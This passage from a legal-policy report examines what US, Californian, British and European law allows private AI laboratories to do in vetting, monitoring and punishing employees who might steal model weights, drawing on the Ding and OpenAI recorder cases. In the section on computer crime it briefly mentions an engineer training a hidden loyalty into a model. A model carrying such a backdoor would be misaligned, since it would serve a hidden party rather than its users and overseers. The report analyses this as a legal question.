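| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Outside reports without notice, consent and a copy | Federal agencies may withhold the copy in national security investigations | Investigating suspected misconduct |
| California background-report act | Outside reports without fuller disclosure; old convictions | A regulator explicitly requires a search for the old records | Investigating suspected misconduct |
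| California Fair Chance Act | Asking about convictions before an offer | A law requires the criminal check | None for security |
| California credit-report rule | Credit reports on applicants | A law requires the information | The post involves access to trade secrets |

The law limits what a private lab may ask about citizenship and national origin, and about convictions early in hiring. It restricts polygraphs even more. Even a defence contractor cannot use the defence exemption to test its own staff, because the government has to give the test. A lab has more freedom to check credit reports, since model weights are plainly trade secrets, and to investigate someone already under suspicion.

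No exception that a laboratory can use on its own lets it decide that its work is a matter of national security and screen staff accordingly. Congress and the California legislature left that judgement to public authorities. The Fair Chance Act comes close to departing from this, because it counts the rules of the securities industry's self-regulatory organisations as federal law. Those organisations are private, but federal statute gives them their role and a federal agency oversees them, and no AI industry body has that status.

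California's SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own published security frameworks, so a laboratory might also argue that state law requires early criminal checks if its framework promises them. This argument would probably not persuade a court, because the company wrote the requirement and could delete it.

British law gives employers more freedom. Section 192 of the Equality Act 2010 allows anyone to do what is proportionate to safeguard national security, without a government instruction. A laboratory in London could rely on it, but would have to persuade a tribunal that its checks were proportionate. EU law is stricter on criminal records. Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to process them only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for AI models includes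 background checks on staff who can reach unreleased weights among its measures against insiders, but signing the code does not provide that legal authorisation.

### One engineer, two applications

Suppose a software engineer applies in the same month for a job with access to model weights at a Californian laboratory and for a Q clearance, which the Energy Department requires for access to the most sensitive information on nuclear weapons. She was born in China and is now an American citizen. Her brother works for a Chinese state-owned company. She owes $40,000 on credit cards, has an eight-year-old conviction for drink-driving and used cannabis last year.

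| Question | For the Q clearance | For the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Are you a citizen? | She must be | It may ask whether she can legally work, and check her export status if the post involves controlled technology |
| Who are your relatives abroad? | She must name her brother; investigators can check intelligence files | Asking only foreign-born applicants invites a national-origin claim, and the company cannot see intelligence files |
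| Have you been convicted? | She must disclose it, despite its age | It may ask only after an offer; an outside firm may not report a conviction that old |
| Do you have debts? | She must disclose serious arrears; investigators pull her credit file | It may order a credit report with her consent |
| Have you used drugs? | She must disclose the cannabis, which counts against her | California forbids questions about past cannabis use |
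| Have you had psychiatric treatment? | She must disclose certain conditions and hospital stays | Nothing before an offer; afterwards, only job-related examinations given to everyone entering that role |
| What do you post online? | Investigators may search public posts | It may read public posts but may not ask for her passwords |
| Will you take a polygraph? | The department can require it for some posts | It may not ask |
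| What if you lie? | Up to five years in prison | It withdraws the offer or dismisses her |
| What if we refuse you? | Written reasons and a hearing, but almost no court review of the merits | Often no reasons, but she can sue for discrimination |

The laboratory can investigate her debts nearly as well as the state can. It is at the greatest disadvantage in investigating her brother, the fact a counterintelligence officer would care about most. Even if it asks every applicant the same question, which is safer, it can check her answer only against public records. It would not know whether her brother's employer works with Chinese intelligence, or whether she has met a Chinese intelligence officer.

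Whether the law allows a question about cannabis use depends heavily on who is asking. California's ban does not apply to posts that require a federal background investigation or clearance. If the laboratory won a classified contract and assigned her to it, investigators could ask her about cannabis even though her employer could not.

### Help from the federal government

The US government already screens some private workers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), describes two programmes. In one, the Transportation Security Administration checks the identity, criminal history and possible terrorist links of people who work in secure areas of ports. In the other, chemical plants had to have staff and visitors screened against the terrorism watchlist. That programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism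 before Congress let the law behind it lapse in July 2023. Neither programme would help a laboratory much in identifying a spy, since both screen mainly for terrorists and criminals, and neither covers AI companies.

Mitch and colleagues suggest three ways to extend such help to laboratories:

- The government could give full clearances to researchers in sensitive posts even where no federal contract is involved. That would bring continuous checks of criminal, financial and terrorism databases, but only citizens could take part.
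- It could run selected parts of the investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, and leave the decision on employment to the company. Foreign nationals could take part, but the agency that runs clearance investigations would need new legal authority.
- Laboratories could submit names for screening and get back a simple pass or fail.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, a period that ended on 3 October. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, but the memorandum commits no agency to provide it and is subject to available funds. A president also cannot waive California's employment statutes by memorandum.

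A Just Security article suggests a way around California's disclosure rules, in which the government would keep the intelligence and send the laboratory only a recommendation on access. Congress could also override the state's procedural requirements for a narrow set of AI jobs and leave other protections in place.

The recommendation would be useful because it would draw on files that no company can see, but it could leave applicants worse off than people seeking clearances. Egan knew why the Navy had refused him, whereas an engineer whom a laboratory rejects after a bare "fail" from a federal database might never learn the reason, or even that they had been checked. Mitch and colleagues warn that such databases can contain incomplete or outdated information and can flag the wrong people. Any such scheme would need written reasons where secrecy allows, and an appeal to someone outside the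 company.

### The case against wider vetting

American laboratories depend on foreign researchers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University found that in 2023 about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States had been born or educated abroad. Of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other top AI conferences, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Just Security, which cites both figures, argues that researchers whom American laboratories shut out will go elsewhere, and that China is recruiting hard. Some Trump administration officials, however, regard Chinese employees at technology companies as a security weakness, according to *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint.

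The worry about discrimination has a precedent in the China Initiative, the Justice Department's campaign against Chinese economic espionage from 2018 to 2022. The department charged several academics of Chinese origin who were later acquitted or had their charges dropped, and it closed the program after critics argued that it had fostered suspicion of people because of their ancestry. A company with fewer safeguards than a federal prosecutor could easily repeat the mistake, particularly if rejected applicants never learn the reason.

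Screening by nationality would also miss many of the people it is supposed to catch. Ames, Hanssen, Snowden and Teixeira were all American citizens with clearances. Vetting of any kind tends to miss people who change after they join. Aviv Nahum, who runs a start-up that sells tools for detecting insider risks, told the Wall Street Journal that companies often verify someone's identity once and trust what they do afterwards. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the government moved to continuous checks on clearance holders for the same reason. Mitch and colleagues add that checks aimed at terrorism and espionage may overlook careless or greedy staff.

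These objections are much weaker against checks on identity and conduct. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who got American technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. They also describe a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. A laboratory can verify an applicant's identity without considering where she was born.

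State Department rules on defence technology offer a model. One provision lets a company screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their agents, instead of barring people for their nationality alone. Just Security recommends adapting this to AI, with stricter checks for staff who have more access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watchlists. Those who query unreleased models or run tests on biological or cyber weapons would also have their foreign contacts reviewed, and the few who can move raw weights would face scrutiny modelled on the clearance guidelines.

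Laboratories would still exclude some people by nationality, since the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals to receive weapons data. The authors therefore expect laboratories to keep Chinese nationals out of certain weapons-related tests, but not away from models in general. Laboratories would ask the most intrusive questions of a small group, roughly the people with access to weights whom Anthropic does not claim its ASL-3 standard would stop.

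## Watching staff at work: what a private employer may monitor

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reported the charges in 2024. Prosecutors said Ding began copying confidential files after three years at Google and put more than 500 of them into a personal cloud account over about a year. To avoid detection, he first copied them into a notes app and turned them into PDFs. He also travelled to China twice for business meetings and, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, did not tell Google about either of the Chinese companies he was involved with. In December 2023 Google noticed some uploads and sent an internal investigator to question him. Ding said he had no intention of leaving, then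 booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

A clearance holder would have had to report the trips and the companies. Ding might have kept quiet anyway, but a federal agency could have checked the government's border records for unreported trips. Google could not see those records.

### What cleared staff accept

Agencies must be able to record what each person does on a classified network, and the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) assesses whether they can. Under the minimum listed in NITTF's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), the software must capture keystrokes, screens and the full content of emails and chats, track files, and alert analysts to suspicious activity. The government's definition of user activity monitoring (UAM), quoted in NITTF's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, covers activity "at any time, on any device accessing U.S. Government information". Staff sign an agreement acknowledging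 the monitoring, and network banners remind them of it.

Analysts can combine this activity with polygraph reports, financial disclosures, disciplinary files, and mental health and substance abuse records. They may also get border crossings, credit files and Treasury reports on financial transactions from outside the agency. The NITTF list of useful records includes equal opportunity complaints, so a discrimination complaint may go into the insider-threat file of the employee who made it. Partly to guard against misuse, the guide recommends that lawyers, privacy officers and whistleblower protection officials help design each programme. According to the guide, agencies have found it hard to install the monitoring on some networks for special access programmes.

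Investigators used to re-examine clearance holders every five to ten years. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most federal background investigations, retired nearly all of these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The agency now relies on continuous automated checks of criminal, financial, travel and terrorism records. When the system was new, the agency's director told Stars and Stripes (2021) that a drink-driving charge would show up the next day.

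Sorting through the results is a bigger problem than collecting them. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one recent quarter, 92 per cent of them low-risk, ExecutiveGov reported. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that DCSA's backlog of follow-up investigations from such alerts grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in a quarter. The council, which oversees the reform, rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor".

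Cleared staff must also report on themselves. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, issued by the Director of National Intelligence, generally requires them to submit an itinerary and get approval before private foreign travel. They must report contact with a suspected foreign intelligence service, close continuing relationships with foreigners, and any contact with a foreigner that involves exchanging personal information. Casual public encounters are exempt. People with Top Secret or Q access must also report marriages, foreign flatmates who stay more than 30 days and windfalls of $10,000 or more. All cleared staff must report colleagues who show unexplained wealth, abuse alcohol or resist security rules. Staff who fail to report can lose their clearance.

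Like the two-person rule, the directive does not apply to the people at the top. It exempts the President, the Vice President, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. It does cover private employees. DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* counts more than a million cleared staff at 12,000 contractor facilities, who accept these duties because their employers do classified work.

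Intelligence agencies also review what their current and former staff write. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled against a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for this prepublication review. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but the Court still let it take his profits. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), the Fourth Circuit upheld the current review systems as reasonable.

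A laboratory can require current employees to get approval before publishing papers or posts about their work, and it can sue former employees who reveal trade secrets. It would struggle to enforce a lifelong duty to submit manuscripts for review even when they contain no secrets. California courts refuse to enforce confidentiality terms broad enough to keep people from working in their field, as a state appeal court did in *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020).

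### On the company's own systems

The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting communications, and the Stored Communications Act forbids unauthorised access to stored ones. Employers mostly rely on two exceptions.

The first is consent. Under the Wiretap Act, one party to a communication can usually consent to its interception, and staff give that consent when they sign a monitoring policy. Their consent covers only what the policy describes. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a federal appeals court held that an employee who had accepted monitoring of her sales calls had not agreed to let her employer listen to her private calls.

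The second exception is for the provider of the service. A company that runs its email system may intercept messages where necessary to protect its rights or property, and may read what the system stores. Another appeals court applied this rule in *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003) to an insurer that had searched an agent's stored email. The exception is less reliable when an outside firm hosts the messages. In 2008 the federal appeals court for California held that a pager company broke the law by giving a city, its customer, transcripts of a police officer's texts. A laboratory that uses an outside chat service therefore needs its staff's consent.

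With a clear signed policy, a laboratory in California can probably do nearly everything on its own machines that NITTF asks of agencies, including logging keystrokes and screens. It can also log the questions staff put to internal AI tools. The criminal complaint against the OpenAI engineer cites his queries to a workplace tool about meeting rooms, their capacity and the location of "leadership and exec" meetings, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character", Mint reported.

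### Beyond the company's systems

| What a laboratory might want | What the law allows in California |
|---|---|
| Sound recordings of confidential meetings | Only with the consent of everyone in the conversation |
| Silent video of a conference room | Usually lawful with notice; no recording in toilets or changing rooms |
| Personal messages, email and social media | It may not generally ask for anything private |
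| The location of a private car | No tracking device without the owner's consent |
| Political activity outside work | It may not control or punish it |

The recording rule is a criminal law that applies to the company as well as to spies. If OpenAI had hidden its own microphone in the conference room to catch the engineer, it could have committed much the same offence as the one prosecutors charged him with. It installed a camera instead, which, according to The Korea Times, filmed him entering the room and checking behind the television.

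Section 980 of California's Labor Code defines "social media" broadly enough to include texts and email. An employer may ask an employee for personal content that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, but may use it only for that investigation. This exception helps only once a company suspects someone, so it does not allow continuous checks like the government's.

California courts have held that section 96(k) of the Labor Code, which mentions other lawful conduct outside working hours and away from the workplace, creates no new rights. It only lets the state's labour commissioner pursue claims based on rights employees already have.

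A laboratory could therefore require all staff to report any foreign official who approaches them about their work. Requiring them to report every foreign friend would be legally much riskier, because the duty would fall mainly on immigrants. OpenAI relies partly on training. Mint reported that one training scenario involves a spy who brings a child to a playground, befriends an employee there and asks about the employee's work. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

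The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees since January 2023. A laboratory must tell staff what data it collects and why, and may keep the data no longer than reasonably necessary for that purpose. Staff can ask for a copy of their data or for its deletion, though the company may refuse to delete what it needs for security. Regulations in force since January 2026 require a written risk assessment if software infers an employee's reliability or behaviour from systematic observation, a description that closely fits insider-risk scoring. Companies that used such software before then have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

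Federal labour law protects most private employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. A laboratory may routinely monitor work chat, but it may not spy on staff because they are organising, and its confidentiality rules may not forbid them to discuss their pay. This protection does not extend to supervisors and usually does not cover concerns about a model's danger to the public, though other laws protect some staff who report such concerns.

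### Software that watches staff

Monitoring thousands of people produces more data than a security team can read, so companies increasingly use AI to pick out what looks suspicious. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90 per cent of American managers reported having at least one tool that automates some part of management, compared with 79 per cent in Europe and 40 per cent in Japan.

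On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone by relying solely on an automated score, classification or recommendation. If an employer relies "primarily" on such an output, a person must corroborate it from the underlying data or other evidence, such as witness interviews, or the employer may not use it. The act does not define "primarily". The article gives the start date as 1 July 2027, though The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives 1 January.

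The act excludes firewalls and tools that manage logins, so a laboratory can let software block an engineer's access without waiting for a person, but a person must decide whether to fire her. It is less clear whether an automatic suspension from work counts as discipline. The act could also help other insiders, because an employee dismissed mainly on a system's output may request a description of the data about her that the system used, and so learn what gave her away.

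An earlier version, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have required employers to give notice before using such tools and would have covered independent contractors, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The final act does neither. Contractors such as those who gained access to Mythos Preview would therefore probably have to rely on other laws for protection from automated decisions.

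A second law, AB 1883, will prohibit employers from using AI surveillance to infer emotions from January 2027. It has a safety exception, but the scope of that exception is uncertain. Security teams often treat resentment as a warning sign, and an AI tool that scans messages for angry employees would probably be unlawful unless the exception covers it. Neither California law applies to federal agencies monitoring staff with security clearances.

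### London, Munich and Zurich

In Britain and the EU, a signed policy gives an employer much less legal protection. Data protection authorities generally regard an employee's consent as invalid, because few people feel free to refuse their boss. Instead, a company usually has to show that its legitimate interest in the monitoring outweighs the intrusion on staff, and it must assess the risks in writing before starting any highly intrusive monitoring.

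Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind Britain and Switzerland as well as the EU's members, show the limits on monitoring staff. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the court found that Romania had failed to protect an engineer whose employer read his private messages on a work account without first telling him the extent of the monitoring. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), it accepted a supermarket's hidden cameras because the manager had good reason to suspect serious theft and filmed for only ten days.

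German law is stricter about routine surveillance. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court threw out evidence from a keylogger on a web developer's work computer because his employer had no concrete suspicion of him before installing it. The employer had told staff about the logging, but the court did not consider that enough. American agencies have to log keystrokes on classified networks whether or not they suspect anyone.

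Anthropic and OpenAI both have offices in Munich, where staff can elect a works council. Under the Works Constitution Act, the council must agree to any technical system suited to monitoring employees, and a conciliation board decides if the council and the company cannot agree. The council could block a security measure or make a laboratory narrow it. But once they have agreed, the company cannot change the terms on its own, which is rare among the controls a private laboratory uses. The council does not represent senior executives, so such an agreement would not normally apply to the insiders Forethought worries about most.

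Swiss law does not give works councils this veto, but an ordinance under its labour law bans systems meant to monitor employees' behaviour. Employers may use monitoring systems for other purposes, such as security, if they design them so that they don't harm staff's health or restrict their freedom of movement. A laboratory in Zurich also takes a legal risk if it helps American investigators, because Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it a crime to carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. Questioning an employee on the FBI's behalf might count as such an act.

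The EU's AI Act has banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025. EU data protection law also restricts decisions made by software alone that seriously affect someone, a rule eight years older than California's. State employers have more latitude. In Britain, section 26 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lifts many data protection duties where national security requires it, and a minister can certify that it does. A private laboratory can also invoke the section, but without a certificate it would have to prove the need itself.

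### Where a company may search more freely

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, including when it is the employer. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a psychiatrist at a state hospital had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his desk and filing cabinets. Public employers may search offices for work-related reasons without a warrant if the search is reasonable. But under the lead opinion, this standard does not necessarily apply to a closed handbag or briefcase that someone brings to work.

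Private companies face no such limit. On 5 October the OpenAI engineer left his bag unattended in a room at the office, and security staff opened it. They found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder, according to the complaint that CBS News describes. They did not need a warrant, and courts generally admit evidence that a private party found on its own initiative. The contrast is less sharp for staff with security clearances, because they consent in writing to much of the government's monitoring.

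Companies have less of this freedom when they work closely with the government. Courts treat a private searcher as a government agent if officials knew of the search and went along with it, and the searcher meant to help them. A laboratory that searched its staff at the FBI's request, perhaps under one of the partnerships in the June 2026 White House memorandum, could be subject to the Fourth Amendment.

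California's constitution also contains a right to privacy that binds private companies. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), the director of a home for abused children had hidden a camera in an office to find out who was viewing pornography there at night. The state's Supreme Court found that this intruded on the privacy of the two women who used the office by day. It still rejected their claim because the director had a strong reason and had tried to film only at night. The home might have lost if the camera had run all day for no particular reason.

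### A private dinner and a week of odd queries

An engineer in San Francisco maintains the servers that hold a laboratory's model weights. One Saturday she has dinner with a foreign consul. Over the next week she asks the laboratory's internal AI assistant who can approve access to the weights, when those people are on holiday and which of them share an office. A colleague who saw her at the restaurant tells the security team.

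The company can see every query, along with her work email, file access and badge records. It may hire an investigator to watch her in public places, but it may not put a tracker on her car or record her conversations. The queries may have an innocent explanation, such as planning holiday cover, or she may be gathering evidence for a complaint about lax security.

The company may ask her about the dinner, but she may refuse to answer. It could then cut off her access and, because most employees in California work without a fixed term, probably dismiss her. If it reasonably suspects misconduct, it may also ask for relevant personal messages, but it cannot search her phone without her permission.

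The company can keep the logs for as long as it reasonably needs them for security or a possible lawsuit, if it has told staff how long that is or how it decides. An employee can ask for a copy of much of what the company holds about her, although it may withhold trade secrets and legal advice.

If she held a Q clearance at a nuclear weapons laboratory, she would probably have had to report the dinner, since it was private and she and the consul would almost certainly have exchanged personal information. Her silence would be a violation even if the evening was innocent. Her security officer could check her recent travel and finances, and ask counterintelligence staff about the consul. Clearance holders consent to searches of their financial and travel records while they have access and for three years afterwards. Federal rules require agencies to keep the records of an insider-threat inquiry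 for 25 years after it closes.

The officer could not tap her private phone either. That takes a court order, which the FBI would have to seek. A laboratory can go to the FBI and may hand over its own logs without a warrant, but it must first notice the problem and decide to report it. Google reported Ding, and the FBI got warrants for his house and cloud account, but by then he had resigned.

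## Punishing a rogue employee: civil remedies and criminal law

Dismissal is the fastest punishment a laboratory has, but Google could not use it against Linwei Ding because he had already resigned. Once an insider has left, the company can sue or report the insider to the authorities, and only the authorities can put anyone in prison.

### What a company can take away

Most employees in California work "at will", so a laboratory can dismiss them without giving a reason, but not for a reason the law forbids, such as their ancestry or a protected complaint.

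Laboratories pay many of their staff partly in shares that vest, or are earned, over several years. An employee who is dismissed or resigns also forfeits any shares that have not yet vested. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court let a financial firm keep the unvested shares of a stockbroker who had resigned. For a senior engineer, the loss can exceed any fine a court is likely to impose. The threat is weak against someone whose shares have already vested or who expects a fortune elsewhere. Some contracts let the company cancel vested shares too, a power that leadership can also use to keep critics quiet.

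Staff usually sign confidentiality agreements, and a company can sue anyone who breaks one. It has to prove its losses, and California courts will not enforce a contractual penalty that bears no reasonable relation to the likely harm. Collecting the money is even harder. Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project in 2016 and founded a start-up that Uber bought. Arbitrators ordered him to pay Google a sum that reached about $179 million with interest and costs, and he filed for bankruptcy in March 2020. An engineer who leaked the weights of a leading model could do far more damage, and few engineers have as much money as he had.

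### Suing over stolen secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights behind Anthropic's ten controls would easily qualify. A laboratory that left sensitive code open to most of its staff might have to work harder to prove the reasonable steps. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner can sue the person who took the secret, and anyone who acquired or used it with reason to know that someone had stolen it. The act offers three main remedies:

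- An injunction forbids the defendant to use or disclose the secret. A judge can issue a temporary one within days.
- A seizure order sends federal officers to take a laptop or drive before the defendant knows about the case. The owner must show that the defendant would hide or destroy the material if warned, and the court must hold a hearing within seven days. The owner may not take part in the seizure and is liable if it turns out to be wrongful.
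- Damages cover the owner's loss and the thief's gain, or a reasonable royalty. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice as much again.

In a seizure, law enforcement officers briefly use the state's coercive power on the company's behalf, but they can take only the copies they find. An American injunction also has little effect on a defendant in Beijing.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's laboratory, xAI, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer it accused of copying confidential files shortly before he resigned to join OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor while xAI tried to recover its material. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get trade secrets. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, a judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 without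 leave to amend, because even in a revised complaint xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from the former employees. A laboratory with a good case against an engineer who took its files may therefore have no case against the much richer company that hired him.

OpenAI is now making the same kind of claim. In November, it responded to a lawsuit by Apple by alleging that Apple and two former employees had misappropriated its trade secrets, according to WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026). One of them had worked at OpenAI for six months before returning to Apple. OpenAI says he sent dozens of documents about prototypes to his personal phone numbers, then presented OpenAI's projects to Apple executives at Apple's request. The court has yet to rule.

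These suits depend on evidence that someone took something. If an engineer simply remembers how an unreleased model was trained, many employers outside California would rely on a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a rival for some months after leaving. California voids these clauses in almost all employment contracts, and since 2024 a statute has extended the ban to contracts signed in other states. The state's courts also refuse to keep someone out of a job on the theory that she would inevitably use what she knows, as an appeal court held in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). The Defend Trade Secrets Act similarly lets a federal judge limit someone's new job only on evidence that she threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because of what she knows. xAI said it had such evidence against Li.

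The ban therefore removes the one tool that would keep a laboratory's ideas from a competitor until they were out of date. It also protects staff who leave because they distrust their employer. British courts enforce non-compete clauses that are no wider than the business reasonably needs. German law allows them for up to two years if the employer pays at least half of the employee's former earnings.

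### Valid passwords and *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed their permitted access. It also lets victims sue for compensation and an injunction, usually if the offence caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. For a time, prosecutors and employers used it against staff who misused their work accounts.

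The Supreme Court largely ended that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for about $5,000 in an FBI sting. He used his own password, and his job entitled him to look up the record. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The act covers people who enter files, folders or databases that are closed to them, but not people who open permitted files for a bad purpose. The majority wrote that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who break their employer's computer policy, for example by reading the news on a work laptop.

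An engineer who works with model weights and copies them to sell therefore probably doesn't break the act's rules on access, though trade-secret law still applies to him. An engineer who gets into a closed project that she has no permission to see probably does break them. The Court did not decide whether a written policy is enough to make a file off-limits or whether that takes a technical barrier. OpenAI's closed projects would give it a much better claim than its shared code repository.

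Some other provisions do apply to people with valid logins. The same act makes it a crime to damage a computer intentionally and without authorisation, and "damage" includes impairing the integrity of a program or of data. In August 2025 a federal judge sentenced Davis Lu, a software developer, to four years in prison for sabotaging his employer's network in Ohio, partly with code that locked out his colleagues when the company disabled his account. An engineer who trained a hidden loyalty into a model might be guilty of the same offence, although no court has considered the question.

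California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code, is also wider. It covers anyone who knowingly accesses a system and "without permission" copies or uses its data. The federal appeals court for California held in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) that the law covers a person who logs in with a valid password and then misuses the data. The owner can sue, and the offence carries up to three years in prison. The law exempts acts within the scope of a person's lawful employment.

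### Crimes and maximum penalties

The table gives the longest prison term for one person on one count. A civilian court can also impose a fine of up to $250,000 for a felony, or twice the gain or loss if that is more, so the table lists a fine only where the statute sets a higher one. The last column is relevant to the argument about permission below.

| Crime | Statute | Maximum | Whose permission makes the act lawful |
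|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | 18 U.S.C. 1832 | 10 years | The owner's |
| Economic espionage (theft to benefit a foreign government) | 18 U.S.C. 1831 | 15 years; $5 million | The owner's |
| Taking information through unauthorised computer access | 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(2) | 1 year, or 5 if done for gain | The computer owner's |
| Intentional damage to a computer | 18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(5)(A) | 10 years, more if it injures or kills someone | The computer owner's |
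| Illegal interception | 18 U.S.C. 2511 | 5 years | That of anyone taking part in the conversation |
| Export violation | 50 U.S.C. 4819 | 20 years; $1 million | The Commerce Department's |
| Leaking national defence information | 18 U.S.C. 793 (Espionage Act) | 10 years | The government's |
| Passing it to a foreign government | 18 U.S.C. 794 (Espionage Act) | Life, or death in some cases | The government's |
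| Disclosing nuclear "restricted data" to harm the United States or help a foreign nation | 42 U.S.C. 2274 (Atomic Energy Act) | Life | The government's |
| Breaking a general military order or regulation | Article 92, Uniform Code of Military Justice | 2 years, dishonourable discharge and loss of pay | That of the authority behind the order |

Most of a laboratory's secrets get only the protection in the upper half of the table. The Espionage Act covers information about national defence. Courts define that category broadly but generally limit it to information the government itself guards closely. The Atomic Energy Act covers the design of nuclear weapons. Military law applies to members of the armed forces.

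The export offence is the most likely of those in the lower half to apply to a laboratory's engineer, if the technology is on a control list. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind a rule controlling the weights of the most advanced closed models, but its June 2026 letter to Anthropic showed that it can impose a licence requirement on a single company overnight. Weapons technology falls under a separate law, the Arms Export Control Act, which carries the same maximum penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to a Justice Department complaint against two men in northern California.

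Britain treats some of this conduct more severely. Its National Security Act 2023 allows up to 14 years in prison for taking a trade secret on behalf of a foreign power, and covers people who ought to have known they were working for one. German law allows up to three years for ordinary theft of trade secrets, and five if the thief knows the secret will be used abroad.

### Ding's sentence

Ding was convicted in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The government said 105 of the documents he took were trade secrets, and the judge let him stay free until sentencing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

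The two crimes require proof of different intentions. For trade-secret theft, prosecutors had to show that Ding meant to benefit someone other than Google and knew that this would hurt Google. For economic espionage, they had to show that he intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts against Ding for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). His order concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, while he was copying the files (quoted in Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). Ding applied to a talent programme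 backed by the Chinese government only later in 2023, and approaching a foreign government after a theft is weak evidence of intent during it.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The federal sentencing guidelines, which are advisory, suggested zero to six months. Chhabria said this range did not reflect how serious the theft was.

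The range was low because the guidelines measure the harm of a theft mainly by financial loss, and a first offender with little proven loss gets a range of zero to six months. Google still had its files after Ding copied them. For leaks of defence secrets, the guidelines depend largely on how highly the government had classified the material. Jack Teixeira, who sold none of the documents he leaked, got 15 years under the Espionage Act in 2024, and a court-martial later added a dishonourable discharge. The cases differ in other ways, including that Teixeira's leak exposed intelligence on a war in progress. But a thief who had copied a dangerous model and not yet used it could argue at sentencing that his employer had lost very little.

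Ding is appealing his conviction. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network. The department did not need a jury verdict to do this, and Google had no power to impose sanctions itself.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer the FBI arrested over the hidden recorder at OpenAI, has pleaded not guilty. The following account of his conduct consists of prosecutors' allegations.

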